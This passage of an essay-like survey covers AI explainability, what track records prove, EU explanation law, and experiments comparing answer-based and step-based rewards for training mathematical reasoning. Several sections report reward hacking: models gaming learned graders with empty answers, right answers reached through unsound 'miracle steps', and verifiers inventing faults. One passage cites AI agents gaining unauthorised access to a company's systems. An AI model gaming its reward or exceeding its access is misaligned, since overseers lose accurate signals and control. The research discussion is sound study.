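The AI's track record doesn't settle the matter for Susan either. She knows it is usually right, but she has also rechecked her own reasoning and found nothing wrong. She needs to know how likely the AI is to be right when a careful physician disagrees with it, which she can't work out from its overall accuracy.

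Muralidharan and Savulescu think that many algorithms, like Dave's, rely on proxies, which are measurable things that tend to go along with what matters. One American healthcare algorithm used patients' expected medical costs to decide who should get extra resources. Its users could know exactly how it calculated those costs without knowing whether it gave resources to the people who needed them most. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same expected costs, so the algorithm underestimated their needs.

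An obvious objection is that only a system's reliability matters and its arguments add nothing. Suppose system A is right 99% of the time and gives no reasons, while system B is right 80% of the time and gives an argument for each answer. If they disagree on a yes/no question and their errors are independent, A is right about 96% of the time, so it seems that people should always side with A. Muralidharan and Savulescu reply that this depends on the content of B's argument. If it contains conclusive evidence that A is wrong in this case, A's record no longer matters. When B is wrong, its argument will often contain a false claim or a bad inference that an expert could spot. Finding out how often people do spot such faults requires experiments.

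A harder problem arises when an algorithm's stated reason is a good one but not the real one. In another of Muralidharan and Savulescu's examples, a bank's AI rejects Sam, a black applicant with a credit score of 680, and explains that his score is below 720. It usually rejects similar white applicants only if they score below 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so a banker who looks at one case at a time will see nothing wrong. They propose auditing the explanations for consistency, which doesn't require looking inside the algorithm.

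This works when the inconsistency shows up in the explanations. But an AI that cites a credit score for one applicant, a short employment history for the next and a high rent for a third may never contradict itself, even if it treats black applicants more harshly throughout. Auditors would then have to study the pattern of decisions or the algorithm itself. Muralidharan and Savulescu also assume that a person reads the reasons and makes the final decision. When an AI agent acts by itself, there is no such person, and what matters is the reasons it acts on.

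Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people affected by a system's decisions need to know what goals and values it serves, so that they can judge whether an institution should be using it at all. They illustrate this with a system that the Austrian employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. A jobseeker might ask whether being put in the wrong category could harm them, and a list of the factors in the rating wouldn't answer that. Kolářová and Schmude still want a record of how the system works, to show whether the institution kept to its stated values. For example, if an agency promises that its ratings ignore race, somebody has to be able to check whether they do.

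### Accuracy and explanation in medicine

The debate over whether accuracy is enough has been most active in medicine. The philosopher Alex London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that it often is. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding why it helps. Many treatments that made sense in theory, meanwhile, turned out to be useless or harmful. London concluded that doctors should care more about whether careful testing has shown a system to be accurate for a particular use than about whether anyone can explain it.

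This is a strong argument against demanding an explanation of every medical AI. If a well-tested system detects more cancers than one whose reasoning doctors can follow, patients have good reason to prefer it. But the analogy with drugs is imperfect. An aspirin tablet is the same substance in every hospital, while a diagnostic model may be used with different scanners, patients and record-keeping practices in each one, and its developer may replace it within months.

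The best-known reply is a pneumonia case described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015). A system trained on hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. But a hospital that used the system to decide whom to send home would have endangered those patients. The researchers discovered the problem because they could read the rule, whereas testing the system on more records of the same kind would have confirmed its accuracy.

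London could answer that this was a failure of testing. The hospital wanted to know what would happen if it sent certain patients home, and the records showed only what had happened under the existing treatment. A trial of the new policy would have exposed the mistake, but some patients might have died. Reading the rule was quicker and safer, and it worked because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. When nobody has such knowledge, reading the rules will catch fewer mistakes and London's case is stronger.

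The evidence on how often medical AI is right is now impressive. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft reported on a comparison between its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians, who worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. MAI-DxO was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with access to reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

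Suppose, for simplicity, that the AI and a generalist physician make mistakes independently and never make the same one. When they disagree on a very hard case of this kind, the AI will be right about 76% of the time, the physician about 9%, and neither about 15%. So the physician should usually defer to the AI, but in roughly a quarter of these disagreements that would mean accepting a wrong diagnosis. The overall scores don't show which cases those are. The physician can look for them by checking whether the test results support the AI's diagnosis and whether the AI missed an alternative.

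The scores also don't help with some decisions that depend on the diagnosis. Susan and Dave could agree on what disease he has and how long he might live, and still need to work out which treatment suits him.

### What a track record can prove

For a system that has never failed, there is a simple way to calculate how much its record proves. If it fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A failure rate that would make a perfect record very unlikely can be ruled out with some confidence. Setting the chance at 5% gives

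*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 3,000 independent trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

This is good evidence for many purposes, but showing in the same way that a system fails less than once in a million trials takes three million trials without a failure. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. If a bank makes a million decisions a year with a system that fails once in 1,000, about a thousand of them will be wrong.

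The 95% also assumes that nobody has picked out the best results. If twenty companies each have a system that fails once in 1,000 trials, and each runs 3,000 trials, at least one will probably get a perfect record by luck, and customers may hear only about that one. Similar trials also provide less evidence, since 3,000 rewordings of a hundred questions may show little more than the hundred questions alone.

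Above all, the result holds only for cases like those tested. This is a practical form of the *generality problem* for reliabilism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example in which Smith looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. His belief comes from vision, from seeing a tree, and from seeing a maple in good light, and these processes differ in reliability. It isn't clear which one determines whether his belief is justified.

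A medical AI might have made 3,000 correct diagnoses, only 30 of them for children. The rule of three then leaves open a failure rate of up to about 1 in 10 for children. If none of those children had a particular rare disease, the record provides no direct evidence about how well the AI diagnoses that disease in children. Any patient can be described narrowly enough that no earlier case matches. Deciding which differences between patients matter requires some knowledge of medicine or of how the system works. For instance, someone who knows that the system relies on bone density has a reason to worry about its diagnoses of children.

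Durán gives an example of a good track record in one country that didn't hold in others. Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. The local doctors may sometimes have been wrong, but the American results couldn't show who was right. A track record can also become outdated when a developer updates the model, because much of the record then comes from an earlier version.

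Failure rates also count all failures equally. Humphreys objected to reliabilism on the grounds that a few egregious errors can undermine a system's reliability, however rare they are. An AI that misreads one scan in 1,000 in a way any radiologist would notice is safer than one that misreads one in 10,000 and leaves no sign. Durán responded by proposing that a reliable system must meet conditions designed to prevent egregious errors, as well as being right most of the time.

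Even so, testing is often the best that regulators can do. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue that regulators should rely more on validation, with independent bodies testing high-risk systems before and after release. Explanations can be costly or impossible to get for complex systems, and bad ones make people trust wrong answers. But they warn against using validation as an excuse for secrecy, and want developers to provide explanations where the cost is reasonable. Their proposal suits tasks like reading scans, where later tests show who was right, but offers much less for the long-range questions that Ought had in mind.

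### What the law requires

European law gives people a right to some explanation even if a system is accurate. Case C-203/22, which the EU Court of Justice decided in February 2025, began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that the customer couldn't be relied on to pay. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to meaningful information about the "logic involved" in such decisions, and the customer wanted to know what that information had to include.

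The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. It doesn't have to disclose the algorithm, and a complex formula wouldn't be enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might help to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

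The word "actually" matters because a persuasive argument that the customer was a bad risk wouldn't satisfy the Court if the algorithm had used other grounds. On this point the ruling conflicts with the view of Muralidharan and Savulescu that people need a good argument for the decision. The ruling also fits what the customer wanted, since someone who suspects that a company has the wrong address or income on file needs to know which data it used.

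Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from an organisation that used AI in a decision about them. It covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit, when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. An employer could probably do this without knowing much about the model's internal computation.

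Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. The EU has since moved to postpone the requirements for these high-risk systems to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the rules that define which systems are high-risk, and those rules are also to be postponed. It is therefore uncertain how much effect the right can have before then.

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that government action must be *scrutable*, meaning that outsiders can understand the reasons for a decision and identify who is responsible for it. American agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". But Caputo points out that expert agencies were hard to follow long before AI. Justice John Paul Stevens said of one technical case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

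Requiring agencies to give more reasons has not solved this. The US government recently took three years to change one number, its limit on fine particles in the air. It dealt with 700,000 comments and published a 200-page introduction to the new rule. All of the reasons were available, but hardly anyone could have read them. Caputo hopes that AI will help courts and the public find the assumptions that matter in such records.

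For the government's own AI systems, Caputo proposes a dossier that records each system's purpose, testing and versions, and a rule requiring a new legal process whenever a model changes significantly. Courts would defer to agencies that have audited their systems properly. Much of this is outcome-based justification, since the audits would measure things like accuracy and fairness. The rule about changes addresses the problem that a model's track record doesn't automatically apply to an updated version.

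AI agents also raise the question of whether the law can hold anyone to account for conduct that nobody understands. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI must not be made more capable in ways that make it harder to scrutinise. They cite a series of incidents in 2026, including one in which OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Investigators of such an incident want to know whether the agent misunderstood its task or knowingly broke a rule, because the remedies differ.

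Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the opposite assumption, that current AI agents don't have intentions in the way people do. Much of the law makes liability depend on intention, so it could let harmful uses of AI go unpunished. If courts instead judge the risk that an agent's conduct creates, they can assign liability without knowing why it acted. That may be enough to compensate a victim, but it helps less with preventing the next incident, because someone still has to find out what went wrong.

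### Whether people are any more transparent

A common objection to all these demands is that human reasoning is opaque too, so it may seem unfair to ask more of a machine. Nobody can inspect the neurons of a judge or a doctor, and people often explain their decisions with reasons they thought of afterwards. Muralidharan and Savulescu point out that people judge whether an official acted fairly by checking that the official's stated reasons are sensible, consistent and in line with the decisions, not by trying to read the official's mind.

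The objection is right that trusting an AI should not require a complete account of its computation. But institutions do look beyond people's stated reasons when they have grounds for suspicion. Courts in discrimination cases read an employer's private emails to find out whether the official reason for a dismissal was the real one. Judges have to withdraw from cases in which they have a financial interest, even if they could argue their rulings well.

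People also know a lot about how other people go wrong. They can recognise a tired doctor or a biased official, and most have some idea what else a person who is good at one task will be good at. They have much less experience with how AI fails, and a system that does brilliantly on hard questions may fail on an easy one. A fault in a widely used model can also affect every bank that uses it on the same day, whereas a bad loan officer affects one branch.

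Caputo suggests that research on interpretability and related methods may eventually allow checks of AI that are impossible with human officials. Some are already possible. A bank can run the same loan application through a model a thousand times, changing one detail each time, such as the name or address, but it can't make a loan officer forget the earlier versions.

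## Training experiments on accuracy

Before doctors, courts or regulators judge a model, its developers choose whether to train it by rewarding right answers or right steps. Researchers have compared the two mainly on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer and a person can check the steps. Most of their experiments measure how often each kind of feedback leads to right answers, and some also measure how often right answers come from bad reasoning.

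### How the two kinds of reward model work

An outcome reward model reads a question and a complete solution, and estimates the probability that the final answer is right. A process reward model reads the question and the solution up to some point, and estimates the probability that the latest step is right. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes these as

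*p* = ORM(*q*, *x*) and *p*ₜ = PRM([*q*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁], *x*ₜ),

where *q* is the question, *x* the solution and *x*ₜ its step number *t*.

Outcome and process reward models differ mainly in their labels. For an outcome reward model, a program compares each solution's final answer with the known answer, which takes almost no effort. For a process reward model, a person usually has to read the steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked people to mark the first step that contained a major mistake, then labelled every step before it "correct" and every step from there on "incorrect". They trained both kinds of reward model to predict a label after each step, but for the outcome reward model, every step in a solution had the same label, based on whether the final answer was right.

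Suppose a school buys four boxes of 15 pencils and hands out 12 pencils. How many are left? A model writes:

1. 4 × 15 = 50.
2. 50 − 12 = 48.
3. So 48 pencils are left.

The first line should come to 60, and the second, given the first, should come to 38. Both are wrong by ten, in opposite directions, so the final answer is right. Outcome supervision therefore labels all three lines "correct". Under Uesato and colleagues' instructions, all three are "incorrect" because the first mistake is in line 1. But most solutions that begin "4 × 15 = 50" end in a wrong answer, so an outcome reward model trained on many examples can learn to give that line a low score.

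To compare whole solutions, developers have to combine the step scores into one number. The most natural way is to multiply them, which gives the probability that every step is right. If a process reward model gives the three lines above 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the solution scores 0.018, while a sound solution with scores of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99 gets 0.94. Multiplying penalises length, because a solution with 20 steps that each score 0.97 gets only 0.54. A three-step solution with one doubtful step at 0.6 and two at 0.99 gets 0.59, so it would rank higher. *Stop Summation* (2025) uses the lowest step score instead, which would favour the longer solution by 0.97 to 0.6. Adding the scores would be worse than either method, since trivial steps would then raise a solution's score.

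The simplest use of a reward model is *best-of-N* selection, in which a model writes *N* solutions and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Uesato and colleagues combined this with voting. They added up the scores of the solutions that reached each answer, chose the answer with the highest total, and kept its highest-scoring solution. For example, if two solutions reach 48, with scores of 0.4 and 0.5, and one reaches 38, with a score of 0.6, they would choose 48 because its total is 0.9, and keep the solution that scored 0.5. Developers can also use the scores as rewards in training, which is riskier than selection because the model that writes the solutions can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

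### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of outcome-based and process-based training on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems for schoolchildren. In the outcome-based version, they showed a language model five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each problem, trained it on the solutions with right answers, and repeated the process. In the process-based version, they trained the same model to imitate solutions written by people. They also trained an outcome reward model, and a process reward model that learned from 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. For each system they evaluated, annotators checked 200 solutions with right answers for wrong steps.

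| How the model learned | What chose among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewards for right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

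The two training methods produced similar numbers of wrong answers, but correct answers more often came with bad reasoning when the model was rewarded for its answers. In one solution that correctly arrived at 12 face masks, the model had written that there are "2 days in a day". The size of this difference is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both annotators saw it, and 31.7% if one was enough. The 11.4% would be 4.8% or 18.0% under the same two rules. The comparison is also confounded because one model learned from rewards and the other from human examples.

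Uesato and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the outcome reward model agreed with people's step labels on 85% of steps, but with the labels it had learned from on only 77%. They suspected that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer, so the reward model had learned to check steps without step labels. Using its scores as the training reward, instead of rewarding right answers directly, cut the share of right answers with a wrong step from 12.4% to 5.5%. Their most accurate system combined imitation with this kind of training and got 12.7% of answers wrong. Using the process reward model instead gave 12.9%, so the human step labels brought no visible gain over a good outcome reward model.

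Better reasoning also made it easier to tell which answers to trust. When Uesato and colleagues let the system decline the 30% of questions on which its best solution scored lowest, wrong answers fell to about a fifth for the model that imitated people and a third for the model rewarded for right answers. Users of the half-guessing model would get the same advantage from seeing its process.

Outcome supervision suits arithmetic because wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. Uesato and colleagues expected process-based and outcome-based feedback to differ more in other domains. For example, an assistant rewarded for its users' satisfaction might earn high reward by manipulating them.

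OpenAI based its 2023 announcement in favour of step feedback on an experiment by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They used a stronger model, harder problems from a collection called MATH, and far more human feedback. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems as positive, negative or neutral. A neutral step might be valid but misleading. Labellers mostly saw solutions that had wrong answers but high scores from the current process reward model, because each had to contain a mistake the model had missed. Lightman and colleagues estimated that this selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

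They tested the reward models by having each choose from up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 new problems. The process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and it fell further behind the process reward model as the number of solutions increased. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model got 72.9% right, the outcome reward model 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%.

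The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They trained smaller reward models on the same set of solutions, using the large process reward model instead of human labellers. Labelling each step worked best, followed by having the large model judge whole solutions, and then by checking only the final answer. The last two methods both give one label per solution, but checking the final answer always approves a solution that reaches the right answer through wrong steps, while the large model can reject it. Part of the weakness of final-answer checking therefore came from approving such solutions, and the rest came from not showing the reward model where the mistakes were.

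Lightman and colleagues counted a chosen solution as correct if its final answer was correct. Their experiment is good evidence that feedback on individual steps helps find correct answers to hard problems, but they didn't measure how often these solutions contained bad reasoning. They also left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged.

### Why DeepSeek rewarded only answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek did train the model that writes the solutions, and it chose to reward answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an early version, R1-Zero, which received a reward for a right answer and another for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required format. Nobody gave it examples of good reasoning. It wrote 16 solutions to each question, and the training algorithm compared each one's reward *r* with the rest of the group:

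advantage = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and the format is always correct, each right solution has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It applies the same advantage to every word of a solution, so the incorrect line "4 × 15 = 50" would get +1.73 in a solution that happened to end with the right answer, 48.

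Training on this crude signal raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions also grew longer, and it increasingly went back over its work and tried other approaches.

DeepSeek had also tried process reward models and gave three reasons for not relying on them. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to decide whether a step is right, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive to collect on a large scale. Third, a model trained against a learned grader will exploit the grader's flaws, and retraining the grader to prevent this takes more computing power and complicates training. DeepSeek agreed that process reward models are good at choosing among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues had tested them for that use, so the two results don't conflict.

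The objection about gaming applies to any learned grader, and DeepSeek also avoided outcome reward models for reasoning tasks. It used fixed rules to check mathematical answers and ran programs against test cases. Later experiments support its caution about process reward models. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the process reward model's score kept rising during training while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that a language model learned to earn high scores with empty or nonsensical answers. Under a different process reward model, it learned to write a single step and stop. *Stop Summation* found similar failures and added rewards for correct answers as a remedy.

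Rewarding only answers left R1-Zero with reasoning that was often hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek started training with thousands of examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly lowered performance.

### Grading whole proofs

A fixed rule can't check a proof written in ordinary language, because there is no final number to compare with a reference answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025), by another DeepSeek team, returned to grading the reasoning. The team observed that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and approved others with obvious faults.

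They trained a verifier that reads a proof, lists its faults and scores it. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, one with sound overall logic but small errors or gaps gets 0.5, and one with a fatal error gets 0. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs for competition problems. The verifier's reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s*′ was its score and *s* was the mathematicians'.

A verifier could still earn the full reward by correctly giving a proof 0 while describing a fault that didn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore used mathematicians' ratings of the verifier's reports to train a meta-verifier, which judges whether the reported faults are real and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with invented faults earned little. The meta-verifier's average rating of the reports rose from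 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the verifier was trained to increase these ratings, the rise may partly come from it learning to produce reports that the meta-verifier rates highly, whether or not they are better.

Shao and colleagues argued that, although the meta-verifier may itself need checking, and so on without end, each check is easier than the one before, because confirming a reported fault takes less skill than finding it. This let them automate the labelling of new proofs. They ran the verifier on each proof many times and had the meta-verifier review every report of a fault. If enough of the reports that gave the lowest score held up, the proof got that score. If no reported fault held up, the proof got a score of 1. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced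 human labelling completely.

The model that wrote the proofs also had to assess them. In its reward, the proof's score had a weight of 0.76 and the accuracy of the assessment had a weight of 0.24. If the proof was fatally flawed, the model could still earn 0.24 by describing the flaw correctly, but it earned nothing if it called the proof perfect.

For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and used the reported faults to write better versions, for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with the best human score of 90. The same model wrote and checked the proofs, so 64 successful checks are much weaker evidence than 64 independent opinions. However, mathematicians graded the final proofs, and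 the proofs of the problems they counted as fully solved had passed all 64 checks.

This method lies between process and outcome supervision. Each proof gets a single score, as in outcome supervision, but the score depends on the reasoning. The method also avoids one of DeepSeek's earlier objections, since nobody has to define a step. The objection about learned graders remains. Shao and colleagues dealt with it by retraining the verifier as the proofs improved, which DeepSeek had wanted to avoid with R1. A formal proof, such as one written in the language Lean, needs no learned grader.

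### How much a final answer reveals about the steps

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that under certain conditions a single verdict on a long solution contains only modestly less information than a verdict on every step. This may help explain why answer rewards worked so well for R1.

Jia and colleagues take solutions with only a total reward for each, and look for step rewards that add up to those totals. This is like working out a restaurant's prices from bills that show only totals. If soup and pie cost 9 euros together, soup and fish cost 12, and pie and fish cost 11, then soup costs 5, pie 4 and fish 7. Any training method that needs step feedback can then use the reconstructed step rewards.

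Suppose there are *n* solutions of *H* steps each, with total rewards between 0 and 1. Jia and colleagues showed that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the reconstructed rewards predict a new model's average total reward with an error of at most a constant times

*H*^(3/2) × √(*C* × log(*N*/*δ*) / *n*).

Here *N* is the number of scoring rules considered. *C* measures how well the data cover what the new model does. It is the largest factor by which the new model is more likely than the model that produced the data to reach a given situation and take a given step there. Halving the error takes four times as many solutions. Doubling the number of steps takes eight times as many if *C* stays the same, which is a substantial increase but far slower than exponential growth.

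The theorem's three main assumptions are that the data cover the new model's behaviour, that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, and that the true scoring rule is among those under consideration. In the restaurant, if everyone who orders soup also orders pie, the bills can't show the price of soup alone. This matters only when a customer orders soup without pie.

Good coverage is hard to achieve with language models. If a "situation" means everything the model has written so far, a situation late in a long solution is almost unique, and *C* can be enormous. Poor coverage also weakens the standard guarantees for step feedback, so the comparison between the two kinds of feedback still holds, but both guarantees are weak.

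The assumption about sums matters more for trust in a model's reasoning. If the reward is 1 for a right answer, the pencil solution gets 1, and any step rewards that add up to 1 must give credit to its wrong lines. The theorem implies that answer feedback can teach a model to earn the reward almost as efficiently as step feedback can. It doesn't imply that the model will reason soundly, unless unsound reasoning lowers the reward.

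Jia and colleagues concluded that any advantage of step feedback in practice probably comes from the limits of current algorithms. These limits can be severe. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves that if *m* complete chains of thought are enough to learn with an error rate of *ε*/24, then at most (40*M*/*ε*)(1 + *m*) final answers are enough for an error rate of *ε*, where *M* is the length of each chain. But the learner in the proof tries every possible way of filling in the missing chains. For ten chains of 100 binary symbols, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, which is more than any computer could try.

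Lightman and colleagues found that a model can still learn more from the same solutions when each step is labeled. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how hard the labels are to get. A program can check thousands of answers in the time a person takes to read one solution. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of a compliance assistant that reaches a verdict through 12 steps of legal reasoning. Process supervision needs a label for each step, from a human expert or a process reward model, while outcome supervision needs only the final verdict.

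### Whether answer rewards also improve reasoning

Rewarding answers should improve reasoning if sound reasoning is more likely to produce right answers. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned this into a theorem about the algorithm that trained R1-Zero. Let *α* be the chance of a right answer after sound reasoning, *β* the chance after unsound reasoning, and *p* the share of solutions with sound reasoning. In a large group of solutions, the average advantages are

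(1 − *p*)(*α* − *β*)/*σ* for sound reasoning and −*p*(*α* − *β*)/*σ* for unsound reasoning,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as *α* is larger than *β*, training makes sound reasoning more common. If *α* is 0.9, *β* is 0.2 and *p* is 0.3, the averages are about +1.0 and −0.43. But one in five unsound solutions still reaches the right answer and gets the full positive advantage. If a model already knows the answers by heart, *β* is close to *α* and the pressure towards sound reasoning almost disappears.

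Wen and colleagues examined whether rewarding models for right answers teaches them anything new. Given enough attempts at each problem, a model without this training often solves as many problems as a trained one, so some researchers had suggested that the training only makes existing abilities more dependable. Wen and colleagues counted a right answer only if the reasoning behind it was also sound. They used a small language model to judge the reasoning and checked its reliability by hand. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead even with 1,024 attempts per problem. Many of the untrained model's right answers had probably come from bad reasoning.

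Rewarding a model for right answers doesn't remove bad reasoning, however. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined right answers from a small model trained this way and sorted the bad reasoning behind them into six types. In one type, the method is wrong but happens to give the right answer, as when someone simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. In another, which they called a miracle step, the model gets stuck and then writes down the right expression without deriving it.

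Mang and colleagues suspected that miracle steps came partly from memory. They made the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other kinds of bad reasoning. Blind guessing can't explain these rates, because the problems came from competitions and had far too many possible answers.

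Larger models also reached right answers through bad reasoning, but less often. Mang and colleagues tested leading 2025 models on 32 problems that the small model had solved only through bad reasoning. Reasoning was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and in 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates would be lower on ordinary problems, because the 32 were chosen to expose this fault.

They then trained a reward model to grade the reasoning against a marking scheme written for each problem. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the small model solved 62.6% of 2024 AIME problems with sound reasoning, compared with 26.7% under answer rewards, and miracle steps became 71% less common. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) had a model write its own marking schemes. Rewarding it only for reasoning that met them, without checking its answers, steadily raised its accuracy,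 while random rewards did not. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) describes a small experiment with small models. Rewarding only steps gave the highest accuracy, but giving steps 90% of the weight and answers 10% produced the most logically valid reasoning.

Even sound reasoning may have little to do with the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle by rewarding correct answers. To measure how much the reasoning mattered to the answer, they cut it short at each point and checked whether the answer's probability changed. To measure whether the reasoning was sufficient by itself, they gave it to another model, with and without the question, and checked whether it led to the same answer both times. During training, the reasoning came to matter less to the answer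 on 19 kinds of puzzle and became less sufficient by itself on 17. By the end, the answer hardly depended on the reasoning for 18 of them.

The explanation Yu and colleagues found is that the model didn't need to reason on many of these tasks. Where its reasoning became unimportant and uninformative, training it to answer directly worked about as well. Where training raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, the reasoning reliably became more important. This fits Wen and colleagues' theorem, because rewarding answers favours good reasoning only as far as it helps the model get the answer. Two remedies worked: training the model on a few examples of good reasoning first, and adding the two measurements to the reward, which did not reduce accuracy.

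### Cheaper ways to check steps

Human step labels are still expensive. A common automatic substitute is to have a model continue from a given step many times and check whether it reaches the right answer. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this doesn't show whether the step is right. A model that continues from "4 × 15 = 50" may still reach the right answer by correcting the error or by making a second one that cancels it.

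In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to find the first mistake in a short summary of a model's solution, written by another model. The summary is easier to check than the original reasoning, which on a hard problem can run to many pages of false starts and repeated calculations. Mathematical experts labelled more than 40,000 solutions, mostly ones on which the verifier gave inconsistent verdicts. Wu and colleagues then ran the verifier on a widely used set of training solutions that had been checked only for correct answers, and estimated that about 7% contained faulty reasoning. Using the verifier to choose among solutions raised one model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 55.2% to 73.3%.

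A summary is less reliable for judging the model than for judging its argument. If the model guessed the answer and the summariser tidied up the reasoning, the verifier might approve an argument that the model never made.

Fan and colleagues trained a checker without step labels. It reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step and then gives a verdict on the final answer. In training, its reward depends only on the verdict. They started from a small open model and used 3,200 solutions, each labelled only by whether its answer was right. The checker's score rose from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude 4.7 Opus scored about 79 without special training, and OpenAI's older o1-mini scored 87.9. A process reward model trained on Lightman and colleagues'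 human labels scored 56.5, although it started from a different base model.

This confirms Uesato and colleagues' surprising observation that a model can learn to check steps from labels on answers alone. Fan and colleagues also worked out when it should happen. They measured information in bits, where one bit settles a question whose two answers are equally likely. The checker's written thoughts must contain at least

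(uncertainty about the answer before thinking) − (uncertainty due to wrong verdicts) − (uncertainty about the answer that remains once the correctness of every step is known)

bits of information about which steps are right. Suppose a solution is equally likely to be right or wrong, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If 10% of verdicts are wrong, that subtracts 0.47 bits, and if knowing the steps would leave 0.1 bits of doubt about the answer, the thoughts must contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps. The method should fail if the checker can judge the answer at a glance, if its verdicts don't improve, or if right steps and right answers have little to do with each other. A weak model may also fail to express what it has worked out.

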